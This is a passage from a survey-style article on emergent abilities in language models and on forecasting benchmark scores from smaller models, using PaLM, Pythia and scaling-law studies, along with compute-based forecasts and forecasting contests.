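Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so a score near 0% means the model did not produce valid answers. The successful runs had learned the answer format, which the failed runs had not, and some had also learned a little of the subject matter. The two groups also differed in loss, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001), but the loss on ordinary training text varied smoothly from run to run, with no sign of two groups.

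This suggests that the MMLU threshold in larger models may partly reflect the format. It would be strange for a model to gain knowledge of all 57 subjects at the same moment, but learning to pick a lettered option would raise its scores on every subject at once. Many of the 51 MMLU subjects on Jason Wei's list of 137 emergent abilities would then reflect a single event. But the experiment makes a damaged network relearn something its original version could do, so it is only a rough substitute for independent training runs.

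### Attention patterns that appear suddenly

Zhao and colleagues looked at finished models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed abilities during training and looked for their cause inside the network. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved copies from each training run. The sizes ranged from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size.

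The tasks were simple. In one, the model sees a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token. In another, it reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned the string task, while some smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but the timing still varied widely between seeds for models with the same size and data.

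When a model did learn a task, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighboring checkpoints, which for most of training are 1,000 steps apart out of 143,000. The measure is the probability of a single token, so neither exact-match scoring over many tokens nor a cut-off can explain the rise. But probability does not change linearly with the network's internal values, so a steady internal change can look like a jump, and the plots alone would not prove that something new had happened in the network.

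The stronger evidence comes from the attention heads. At the moment of the rise, several heads changed from attending to all earlier tokens about equally to a definite pattern. In the string task, one head began to attend to the previous token and another to the matching place in the first copy of the string. To check that the patterns mattered, Baherwani and colleagues used activation patching, which transplants part of one network's internal activity into another. It went as follows:

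1. They ran the model from just after the rise on the test text and recorded where each head attended.
2. They ran the model from just before the rise on the same text, and forced one head at a time to attend in the later way.
3. They chose the 16 heads for which this raised the probability of the correct answer most.
4. They forced all 16 at once.

Patching 16 heads in the earlier model recovered most of the later model's performance, so the earlier model already had much of what it needed to use the right information and mainly lacked the ability to find it. Patching fewer heads helped less, so no single head accounted for that ability.

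The result calls for some caution because the researchers picked the heads on the same text they used to measure the gain, which inflates it. They also tested single examples, because different examples of one task emerged at different times. A score averaged over many examples would therefore rise more gradually than the score on any one of them. In the 410-million-parameter models, the top 16 heads for two examples of the string task overlapped by only about 23%, though that is nearly five times what chance would predict.

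To find out why some patterns are hard to learn, the researchers built artificial tasks with known patterns. In one, the network reads 16 random bits and has to output 16 more, each of which depends on three of the input bits. The total loss stayed flat for long periods between sudden drops, which occurred when the network found the three inputs for one output. When the researchers nudged the attention toward the correct positions, the network learned almost immediately and without the sudden drops. Longer inputs made the flat periods longer. In a second task with 512 cells per state, the network made no progress in 10,000 training steps without the nudge.

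More attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues think each head searches for the pattern separately, so more heads mean more chances to find it. If each head had, hypothetically, a 5% chance, a layer with 8 heads would succeed 34% of the time and one with 32 heads 81% of the time. That would explain why the probability of learning an ability rises gradually with size even though each run either learns it or doesn't.

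All these results come from networks far smaller than PaLM, which has about 1,300 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in the study and 360 times as many as the larger Qwen model. PaLM is also about 17 times the size of the 32-billion-parameter model that Du and colleagues trained. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Repeating the experiment at PaLM's scale with ten seeds would take about 70 million chip-hours.

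### Skills and their combinations

The quantization model, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, is one explanation for how the overall loss can fall smoothly if individual abilities appear suddenly. In this theory, a network learns many small, separate skills, called quanta, each of them abruptly. The loss averages over all the text the model reads, and each skill matters for only a small part of it, so many small drops at different times add up to a smooth curve. Baherwani and colleagues tested one skill that Michaud's group had identified, continuing a numbered list, and found that models did learn it abruptly.

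Another theory is that jumps come from combining skills that each improve steadily. Suppose a problem takes five steps. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves 8% of such problems, and at 90% per step, it solves 59%. The same arithmetic applies to exact match on ten tokens, but there the tester chose to require every token to be correct. In a five-step calculation, every step has to be right because a single mistake spoils the result.

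Barak argues on Windows on Theory that emergence is not entirely a mirage. Partial credit would make the curve smoother, but it would measure something other than whether the model solves the problem. For a real task, people often don't know the component steps until someone has solved it, so they can't measure them in advance. Barak concludes that one could forecast a model's loss exactly and still not know which new tasks it would solve.

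The two theories can both be true. Small skills might appear abruptly, as in the Pythia models, while scores on a test that needs several of them improve in a way that depends on which skills the model still lacks. Wei and colleagues suggested building an artificial task from known subtasks to observe this as models grow. The experiments on retrieval chains are similar, but they used small networks trained only on that task.

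### Sharp, unpredictable, or a change inside the model

Arguments about emergence often treat three claims as one: that an ability appears sharply, that its appearance is unpredictable, and that something new forms inside the network. Schaeffer and colleagues defined emergence by the first two, while much of the public interest concerns the third.

PaLM provides only weak evidence that abilities appear sharply with size, because it came in only three sizes and its checkpoints improved gradually on Word in Context. In other model families, much of the sharpness depends on exact-match scoring, small tests or wide gaps between model sizes. There is much better evidence of sharp jumps during the training of one small model, since those jumps remain under continuous measures. But even if an ability appears suddenly within each run, it can still become gradually more common as models get larger.

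How predictable a jump is depends partly on the measure used to predict it. Scores at chance level give no hint of a coming jump. The loss on the same questions sometimes does, but Wei and colleagues could not use it to predict where a jump would occur, and Du and colleagues found their threshold only by training models past it. If the random seed matters as much in large models as in small ones, we could forecast only the probability of a jump in any single run.

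The claim about an internal change needs a different kind of evidence. Berti and colleagues point out that an abrupt benchmark curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. They would test whether a simple mechanism tracks the ability, whether interfering with it changes the behavior, and whether it explains the behavior without referring to the individual parameters. The attention patterns in Pythia do well on the first two tests, for very simple skills. Outside researchers can't run these tests on PaLM because Google never released the model's parameters.

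## Predicting task scores from smaller models

A developer would like to know a large model's scores before paying to train it. Google trained three sizes of PaLM on the same text, which makes it convenient for testing whether someone with only the 8B and 62B models could have forecast the scores of PaLM 540B, which took 8.6 times as much compute as the 62B model. Most forecasting methods are newer than PaLM, and some would have helped far more than others.

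### From compute to loss to score

The usual method, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the traditional approach, has two steps:

1. Train several small models, fit a curve of loss against training compute, and read off the loss of the planned model.
2. Fit a second curve of task score against loss, and read off the score at that loss.

Predicting a model's loss first, then its score from the loss, helps because scores often don't change smoothly with compute, but this works only if all the models train on the same kind of text.

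The first step, predicting the loss, works well. *Skaling* (2026) compares loss formulas by fitting them to low-compute training runs and predicting 112 high-compute ones. Its own formula was off by 0.60% on average, and the Chinchilla formula by about 2.3%. An error of 2.3% can still matter, because by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula it is about as large as the whole drop in PaLM's loss from 62 to 540 billion parameters. Lourie and colleagues (2026) also found that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss. They recommend small experiments mainly for learning how a design behaves as it grows.

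The second step is harder. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the most common curve, the logistic:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss, b is the lowest score (usually chance level) and b + a is the ceiling. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets the steepness. A broken power law is an alternative that joins two power laws, so the score can grow at different rates before and after the break.

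### Many curves fit the same flat scores

An invented example shows why the choice of curve matters. Three models, trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, score 25.0%, 25.1% and 26.0% on a four-option multiple-choice test. For simplicity, the curves below predict scores directly from compute.

| Curve | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 (forecast) | 10,000 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic with a ceiling of 100% | 25.0 | 25.1 | 26.0 | 33.9 | 68.1 |
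| Logistic with a ceiling of 45% | 25.0 | 25.1 | 26.0 | 31.9 | 41.8 |
| Broken power law with the break at 100 units | 25.0 | 25.1 | 26.0 | 26.8 | 28.2 |

All three curves match the measurements, but at 10,000 units they forecast 68%, 42% and 28%. A logistic curve in the logarithm of compute is almost exactly a power law far below its midpoint, so the small models' scores can't be used to estimate the ceiling or predict a later break in the trend. A flat line would fit nearly as well, because on a test of 1,000 questions the standard error of a 25% score is 1.4 points, more than the whole rise in the example.

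Real forecasts can fail in the same way. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Both models scored near zero. The curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100%, but it scored 12%.

PaLM's published scores allow a similar check. A logistic curve from 0% to 100% has only two constants, so the scores of PaLM 8B and 62B determine it exactly. Plotted against the logarithm of training compute, it gives these forecasts for PaLM 540B:

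| Test | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | Forecast for 540B | Actual 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, answer only | 4.9 | 9.6 | 18.5 | 17.9 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 27.6 | 46.9 | 39.6 |
| MMLU | 25.4 | 53.7 | 80.7 | 69.3 |
| GSM8K, chain-of-thought | 4.1 | 29.9 | 82.6 | 56.9 |

One forecast is almost perfect and the others are 7, 11 and 26 points too high. The two smaller models' scores can't be used to tell which forecasts are accurate, because a curve that passes exactly through both points leaves no error to measure. Starting the MMLU curve at chance level seems more sensible but makes the forecast worse, at 99%. PaLM 8B's 0.4-point lead over guessing determines how steep that curve is, and a lead that small could be luck.

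Scores from two model sizes are sometimes enough to predict the scores of a larger model. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) fitted a formula to variants of Llama-2 7B and 13B. The formula multiplies a term for training compute by a term for prompt length, because extra examples help only as far as the model can use them. Its predictions for Llama-2 70B, which was trained with about five times the compute of the 13B model, were off by 0.2 points on arithmetic, 3.1 on common sense and 2.5 on translation. For Gemma-2 2B, a Google model from outside the Llama family, the common-sense prediction was 26 points too low. PaLM's own forecasts from two model sizes were much worse than those for Llama-2 70B, so the Llama result is weak evidence that two sizes are enough in general.

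### How often the fits hold

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which Samir Gadre and colleagues had tested models of many sizes. If the two-step method works, scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against an exponential function of the loss. They did on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores either fell as models improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or jumped.

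The trend could also change with details that researchers rarely consider. Comparing models trained on different texts requires measuring their loss on a common text, and the choice of that text can reverse the result. On the reading test CoQA, models trained on a collection called RedPajama improved sooner than models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on program code, the C4 models improved sooner. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, although both groups had trained models on C4. The groups differed in model architecture, question format and number of answer options, among other things.

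Hu and colleagues concluded that no single formula fits every task, and trained a small neural network to predict scores instead. The network learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, scored on 66 tasks. For a new run, it takes the scores from the first 20% of training and the model's probabilities for 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%. Its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves.

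The logistic curves had an advantage in this comparison because Hu and colleagues gave them the true loss at each later point instead of a predicted one. Their 3.56-point error therefore comes from the second step alone. On MMLU the logistic curves missed by 3.57 points, compared with 3.87 for guessing each task's average score from the training data. On model families unlike those in the training data, their errors were about four times as large as on repeat runs of familiar models.

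The network ranked two unfinished runs correctly 76.6% of the time, against 63.7% for logistic curves. That is useful for stopping a bad run early, but the network needs the beginning of the run it is forecasting. For PaLM 540B, the first 20% would have taken about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than all of PaLM 62B's training. Hu and colleagues tested the network only on classification tasks, such as multiple choice, so the network might do worse when the model has to write an answer.

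*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more optimistic and argues that benchmark accuracy can be predicted from training compute without predicting the loss first. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because van Adrichem and colleagues classify this work among methods that fit only models already scoring above chance. Forecasting is much easier there than in the case that worries people most, where every available model still scores at chance.

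### Multiple-choice tests and written answers

Multiple-choice scores are hard to extrapolate partly because they have a floor at chance level, and partly because a larger model may assign higher probability to both right and wrong options. Suppose the probability of the correct option doubles from 2% to 4%. The model still fails the question if the most probable wrong option rises from 3% to 5%, but passes if that option rises only to 3.5%. Even an exact prediction of the correct option's probability is therefore not enough to predict the score.

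When a model writes its own answers, the researcher can sample many attempts and estimate the probability of success directly. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used the pass rate at k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. They fitted

−ln(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

where C is training compute and E₀, C₀ and α are constants that change with k. The data came from the Pythia family, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH.

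They then fitted the formula only to models trained with less compute and used it to forecast the score of the model trained with the most. On GSM8K this worked when the largest fitted model had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, or about a thirtieth for 10,000 attempts. Below that, the forecasts became unreliable. Replacing compute in the formula with the probability a model assigns to a correct written solution made the fitted constants much more stable across about five orders of magnitude of compute, but the forecasts were about as accurate as before.

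In the law, the constant E₀ sets a ceiling on the pass rate, however much compute goes into training. For the smallest number of attempts, E₀ was about 2, which gives a ceiling of e⁻², or 14%. A version of the law with separate terms for parameters and tokens gave an E₀ of 3.87, and so a ceiling of 2%. The two versions fit the same models and forecast about equally well, so neither ceiling is likely to be a real limit.

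PaLM 62B used about a ninth of the compute of PaLM 540B, which would have been close enough to extrapolate from, but the two smaller PaLM models would have been too few to fit the formula's three constants. Schaeffer and colleagues got around this problem by using saved copies from the middle of training as extra data points, and Google could have done the same with its two smaller models.

### Getting small models off the floor

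If small models score nothing on a test, one remedy is to make the test easier for them and measure how much help they need. Fine-tuning is one such form of help. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data for a task and found that the more data a model got, the earlier in its development its score began to rise. They described each curve with a bent line:

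score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The score stays at B until the loss L falls below E, then rises linearly with slope A as L falls further. E shifts steadily with the number of fine-tuning examples. Snell and colleagues fitted a formula to this shift and extended it down to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt to predict the loss at which an unmodified model starts to score above chance.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models. Using only saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, they predicted the bend for MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and a grammar test called CoLA, then checked the predictions on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss at the bend. That margin is large compared with the change in PaLM's predicted loss, which falls by only about 0.045 between 62 and 540 billion parameters.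 When they removed the stronger copies from the data, the method could predict 4.3 times ahead in compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only about 2 times on the other tests. They contrast this with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on tasks where small models already did better than chance.

They also made a forecast for APPS, a hard programming test on which Llama 2 70B solved 0.16% of the problems. The method put the bend in the score curve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because Meta released no Llama 2 model of that size.

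The gap in scale between PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B was about twice the largest over which the method had worked. On Word in Context, where PaLM 62B was still near chance, fine-tuning might have shown that the ability would appear at some larger scale, but probably not whether PaLM 540B would have it. The method also predicts only where scores begin to rise, and gives little indication of how high they will go.

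van Adrichem and colleagues leave the model as it is and give it hints. They show it the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden, and vary the amount from nothing to everything. A model that never solves a problem unaided may solve it with half the solution in view. They found that extra hints and extra compute raise scores in much the same way, so they fitted one curve to both:

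score = max(F, l + (A − l) / (1 + e^(−z))), where z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the hint level, F is the floor, and l and A are the lower and upper limits of the logistic part. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

Across five families of models on GSM8K, AIME and a very hard set of expert questions, the method's median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary logistic curves. For the two Qwen2.5 models that had produced a forecast of nearly 100%, it was off by 3 points. On an open family called Delphi, the method used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%. This version mixed each model's predictions with those of a stronger "teacher" model that had seen the solution, instead of using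 written hints.

The method needs correct, readable solutions to every problem, and the teacher version also needs a good teacher with the same vocabulary. Random variation between training runs also adds error. The average error on Delphi was 10.2 points with one run at each size and 3.3 with several. Only the Delphi models differ in scale alone, so the results on the other families also reflect changes in training.

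Of all these methods, hinting would probably have helped someone with two PaLM models the most. GSM8K comes with worked solutions to draw hints from, and eleven hint levels would have given 22 scores per test instead of two, though still from only two training runs.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model expert solutions to process instead of having it write answers. At each token, they record measures such as whether the expert's next token is among the model's five most probable choices, or how uncertain the model is. Even when two models are both too weak to write the solution, the stronger one may score better on these measures. Combining ten measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 candidate predictors, which they choose among by testing on existing data.

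One study predicted how 18 reasoning models would rank on six hard tests. The rank correlation with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, was 0.81 for a combination of the study's predictors and 0.36 for the loss on ordinary text. The study also used the early training of one model, OLMo-3 7B, to forecast its scores after 18 times as much training. The typical error over ten tests was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 using the loss and 5.5 using compute. The errors varied widely between tests, and compute alone was almost exactly right on OpenBookQA, where the study's predictor missed by 6.9 points.

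The best predictor differs from one test to the next, so a forecaster has to choose it from early data and hope it still works later. The long-range forecasts also follow a single model through its training, and Patel and colleagues haven't shown that the same curves connect models of different sizes. Someone forecasting PaLM's scores could have compared how closely the 8B and 62B models followed expert solutions, but would have had little basis for extending the comparison to 540B.

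### Learning from other developers' models

A family with only two or three sizes gives few data points, but data from many families can be pooled. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. Three weighted averages of these scores captured about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%.

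Within each family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the same compute produced different amounts of ability in different families. Ruan and colleagues then used models from every family to fit logistic curves that predict a model's score on another task from its abilities. They predicted GPT-4's performance on multi-step computer tasks from models weaker than GPT-3.5, and several supposedly emergent abilities from models weaker than Llama-2 7B.

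The prediction for a new model therefore combines a line from compute to ability, specific to its family, with a curve from ability to score that all families share. Two PaLM sizes would determine the line, though Ruan and colleagues consider even three to five sizes too few for reliable predictions. Fitting the curve requires other models that can already do the task. No such models existed for the 25 BIG-bench tasks where PaLM 540B was the first to beat chance, so the method could not have helped on these tasks, where a forecast would have been most interesting.

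### What post-training does to the forecast

All these forecasts are less useful for a model that gets substantial training after pretraining, as nearly all released models now do. Two developers can start from the same pretrained model and end up with very different scores. PaLM's scores, for example, rose after instruction tuning.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, deal with this by estimating the score attainable from a given amount of pretraining. They gathered the scores of about 7,000 models, most of them further-trained versions of open models, and estimated the pretraining compute behind each. For each test they fitted a logistic curve to the 98th percentile, the score that only the best 2% of models at each level of compute exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP the fitted scores are 70.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, 56.3% on MMLU-Pro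 (a harder version of MMLU) and 53.9% on the hardest problems in MATH. PaLM 540B, with two and a half times as much compute, scored 8.8% on MATH as a whole.

Better pretraining explains some of that difference, but comparisons of models before and after further training suggest that post-training contributes too. Pretrained models were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it on MATH and a test of following instructions. Pretrained models with more compute also scored lower than smaller ones fairly often, whereas the attainable score rose much more consistently with compute.

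Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves hold over time by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, newer models kept scoring above the old curve, so a forecast from compute alone would have been too low. They checked the curves only at levels of compute that both periods covered, so the good results do not show that the curves hold for a model larger than any in the data, as PaLM 540B was in 2022. After later post-training, a forecast from PaLM 62B would have been most likely to hold on knowledge tests such as MMLU and least likely to hold on mathematics.

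## From scaling results to forecasts of future capabilities

Developers use scaling curves to predict how a planned model will score. Other people want to forecast how much more compute language models need before they can do valuable work, and when someone will pay for that compute. They chain together the same kinds of curves and add a step from test scores to abilities that matter outside tests. PaLM was an early chance to check such a forecast.

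### From compute to abilities in four steps

Lukas Finnveden, who studies AI forecasting, worked through the whole chain later in the year that GPT-3 appeared, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020).

He first estimated that a dollar bought 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at 2020 prices, so $1 billion would buy 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 750 times GPT-3's training compute. The same budget would buy more as hardware prices fell. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who was then writing a long report on AI timelines, expected prices to fall tenfold every eight or nine years.

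The second step is to predict loss from compute. Kaplan and colleagues had one law that predicts loss from compute and another that predicts it from parameters and text, but the two contradict each other beyond about a trillion parameters. There, the compute law predicts that a model can reach a given loss with fewer operations than a single pass over the text required by the other law. Finnveden relied on the law for parameters and text. Under it, 10,000 times the compute would train a model about 200 times as large on about 50 times as much text.

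Finnveden then plotted the GPT-3 models' test scores against loss rather than model size. The models had all trained on the same amount of text, which was more than the small ones needed, so a plot against size would make the small models look too good and understate the gain from scaling. He grouped the tests into 11 categories and rescaled each score so that guessing counts as 0% and his guess at the best possible score counts as 100%. On a test with a chance level of 25% and an assumed maximum of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25) / (95 − 25) = 50%. He then fitted S-shaped curves to the rescaled scores and read off the loss at which they approach the maximum.

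By these curves, near-perfect scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 used, at a cost of around $1 billion. He thought five or six orders of magnitude would more likely than not be enough. That would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices, though he expected better software and hardware to reduce the cost to perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion within a decade.

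No formula converts benchmark scores into practical abilities. Finnveden expected that a model with near-perfect few-shot scores could easily be adapted to customer service, scheduling, copy-editing and routine research help, but probably not to most of the economy. None of the tests requires long-term planning or new scientific ideas. He also warned that models often solve benchmarks through unnoticed statistical shortcuts, so he would not be very impressed by a model fine-tuned to human level on one test. He would be much more impressed by a single model that did well on almost all of them from 100 examples or fewer.

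### PaLM against the GPT-3 curves

Two days after Google announced PaLM, Finnveden added its scores to his graph in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022). He kept the curves he had fitted to the GPT-3 models alone, so PaLM's scores were a test of his forecast.

PaLM's average across the categories fell almost exactly on the curve. The individual categories spread out around it:

| Compared with the curve | Categories |
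|---|---|
| Above | SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests |
| On it | Common sense, reading comprehension |
| Below | Question answering, sentence completion, Winograd tests (which word does a pronoun refer to?) |

PaLM also did much better than GPT-3 on ANLI, a test made of questions that people wrote specifically to fool language models. GPT-3 had scored barely above chance.

Finnveden did not put much weight on the average, because it counts every category equally and the choice of categories is arbitrary. He also noted that the maximum scores were guesses and that he had never had a strong reason to choose S-curves. He found it arguably a little disappointing that PaLM only matched the GPT-3 curve, since two years had passed since GPT-3 and Google's researchers believed they had improved the method as well as the size. He expected newer and harder tests such as MMLU and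 BIG-bench to be more informative than ones that models had almost solved.

The horizontal positions of PaLM's points are less reliable because Google had not reported a loss comparable with GPT-3's. Finnveden instead calculated one from PaLM's size and training text, using the 2020 scaling law. GPT-3 had done slightly worse than that law predicts. If PaLM did too, its true loss was higher than he calculated, the curve would have predicted lower scores for it, and PaLM would look better than forecast. Better training methods would have the opposite effect. Nobody can tell which effect was larger without a measured loss.

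The test also covered only a small increase in compute. PaLM used eight times as much as GPT-3, less than one order of magnitude, while the forecast people cared about extended three to six orders of magnitude ahead.

Finnveden repeated the exercise in May 2023 with PaLM 2 and GPT-4, this time calculating the loss with the Chinchilla formula. PaLM 2 followed the same pattern as PaLM, but its position was even less certain. He relied on leaked figures for its size and training text, and because it had fewer tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio, he estimated a range of 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. The trend line for the average passed through that range.

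OpenAI had published GPT-4 scores for only four of the more than twenty tests in his collection. GPT-4 scored above the curves on ARC, a set of school science questions, as predicted on HellaSwag, and below the curves on WinoGrande and on DROP, which mixes reading with arithmetic. The average was again on trend, or slightly below it if one expected two more years of research to help. This is weak evidence that the trend held, because there were only four tests and scores on three of them were close to the maximum.

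Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* reached a similar conclusion with a more formal back-test, fitting benchmark scores to compute on earlier models and then predicting the scores of later ones. The average score across many benchmarks was moderately predictable. Scores on individual benchmarks were less predictable, but the method still beat guessing each benchmark's usual score.

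### Chinchilla and the size of a brain

The Chinchilla result, that text should grow in proportion to parameters, changed these forecasts in opposite directions depending on what a forecaster held fixed.

Finnveden's method starts from a target benchmark score and infers the loss a model needs to reach it. Models that use compute more efficiently reach that loss sooner, so timelines built on benchmark trends got shorter. By Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula, a model with 84 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens would match PaLM's loss with about a third of PaLM's compute. The corrected 2024 version of the formula puts the figure at nearly 60%.

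The central model in Cotra's 2020 draft report fixes the number of parameters first. It starts from the computing power of the human brain, allows for neural networks being less efficient, and converts the result into a parameter count at which a network might match a person. It then estimates how much text or other experience a network of that size needs. Finnveden reports that the 80% range for the parameter count ran from 3 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁸, so PaLM was already inside it. People usually compare parameters with the brain's synapses, and the brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ of these, or 370 times PaLM's parameter count.

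If the size is fixed, needing more text per parameter makes the goal more expensive. Finnveden put the new ratio into his copy of Cotra's model. The old version gave a model with a trillion parameters about 1.6 × 10¹¹ training examples and multiplied that by about 6.3 for each tenfold increase in size. The new version started from 2.1 × 10¹³ and multiplied by ten. For a network with 10¹⁴ parameters:

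- old: 1.6 × 10¹¹ × 6.3² ≈ 6.3 × 10¹² examples
- new: 2.1 × 10¹³ × 10² ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁵ examples

The second figure is more than 300 times the first, and compute rises by the same factor. Across the whole model, his median estimate of the compute needed rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. Cotra's other estimates, based on the experience of a human lifetime and on evolution, do not use this scaling law and did not change.

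A reader of Finnveden's 2022 post overlaid the Chinchilla graph on the older one and concluded that 10²⁵ FLOP would now achieve what had previously required 10²⁷. Combined with the change to the brain-size estimate, this would put two methods that had roughly agreed in 2020 about four orders of magnitude apart. Finnveden agreed about the directions of the changes but not the figure, because his own forecast had already assumed that the amount of text would have to grow faster than in the graph, and because the losses in the two papers are not comparable.

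Another criticism of the brain comparison, from Epoch AI, is that Cotra's model is highly complex, with many free variables. The model also depends on an analogy between synapses and parameters that no experiment on language models can confirm. Benchmark trends can be checked, but they don't show what score would be high enough.

### Minerva and the forecasting contest

Some forecasters skip the scaling laws and ask people. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician in Berkeley whose research group had helped to create MATH and MMLU, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. They had to predict the best score that any system would have reached by 30 June in each of the next four years, on MATH, MMLU, a video-recognition test and a test of image recognition under deliberate attack. This is how the first year went:

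| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack (images) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

On both language tests, the result fell outside the range that forecasters had considered 90% likely. The MATH result was the bigger surprise. The best score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the crowd forecast did not reach 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast surprisingly bold.

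Small prizes and a restrictive interface may partly explain the forecasters' errors. The prizes came to about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his range, but that MATH would very probably still have been outside it. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without these limits from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. The score reached in June 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

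The system that scored 50.3% was Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text and published on the day the first forecasts fell due. PaLM 540B itself had scored 8.8%, below the 12.7% forecast, so the crowd's error was to miss three changes of method, not to underestimate what a bigger model would do on MATH. Those changes were training on mathematics, writing out the steps, and taking the most common of many answers. Fitting a curve to few-shot scores could not have helped, because the data did not include these techniques. One pass over Minerva's mathematical text takes about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 5% of PaLM's training compute. Increasing the model's size helped less. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* notes that the 540-billion-parameter Minerva was only about seven points better than the 62-billion-parameter one, and he thought further improvement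 by scale alone would be expensive.

Steinhardt then began to register his own predictions, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with those of Hypermind, the open forecasting site Metaculus and a separate tournament. In the second year, the MATH result fell within Hypermind's range, but the MMLU result was again far outside it. Hypermind's median MMLU forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, which Steinhardt had called too low at the time, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023.

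Later forecasts have come closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the scores at the end of that year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40% and the best system got 40.7%. On a test of repairing real software, they expected 88% and the result was 80.9%. Their forecast of 62% was far too low on Cybench, which uses problems from professional hacking competitions, where the result was 82%. Most of these forecasts look accurate, but they covered only about a year, and forecasters had already seen reasoning models by then.

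### Smooth loss, surprising abilities and compute thresholds

Two months before PaLM, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described the combination behind these misses in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Loss falls predictably with scale, so a company can be confident that a larger run will produce a better model and can justify paying for it, but the model's particular abilities are hard to predict. One of their examples was the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic ability. Users can also type anything into such a model, so its developer can't test every use before release. Ganguli and colleagues worried that predictable returns would push companies to build and deploy models quickly, and that unexpected abilities and uses would emerge after release.

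The argument holds even if abilities improve gradually, because the loss alone does not show which useful or dangerous tasks the next model can do.

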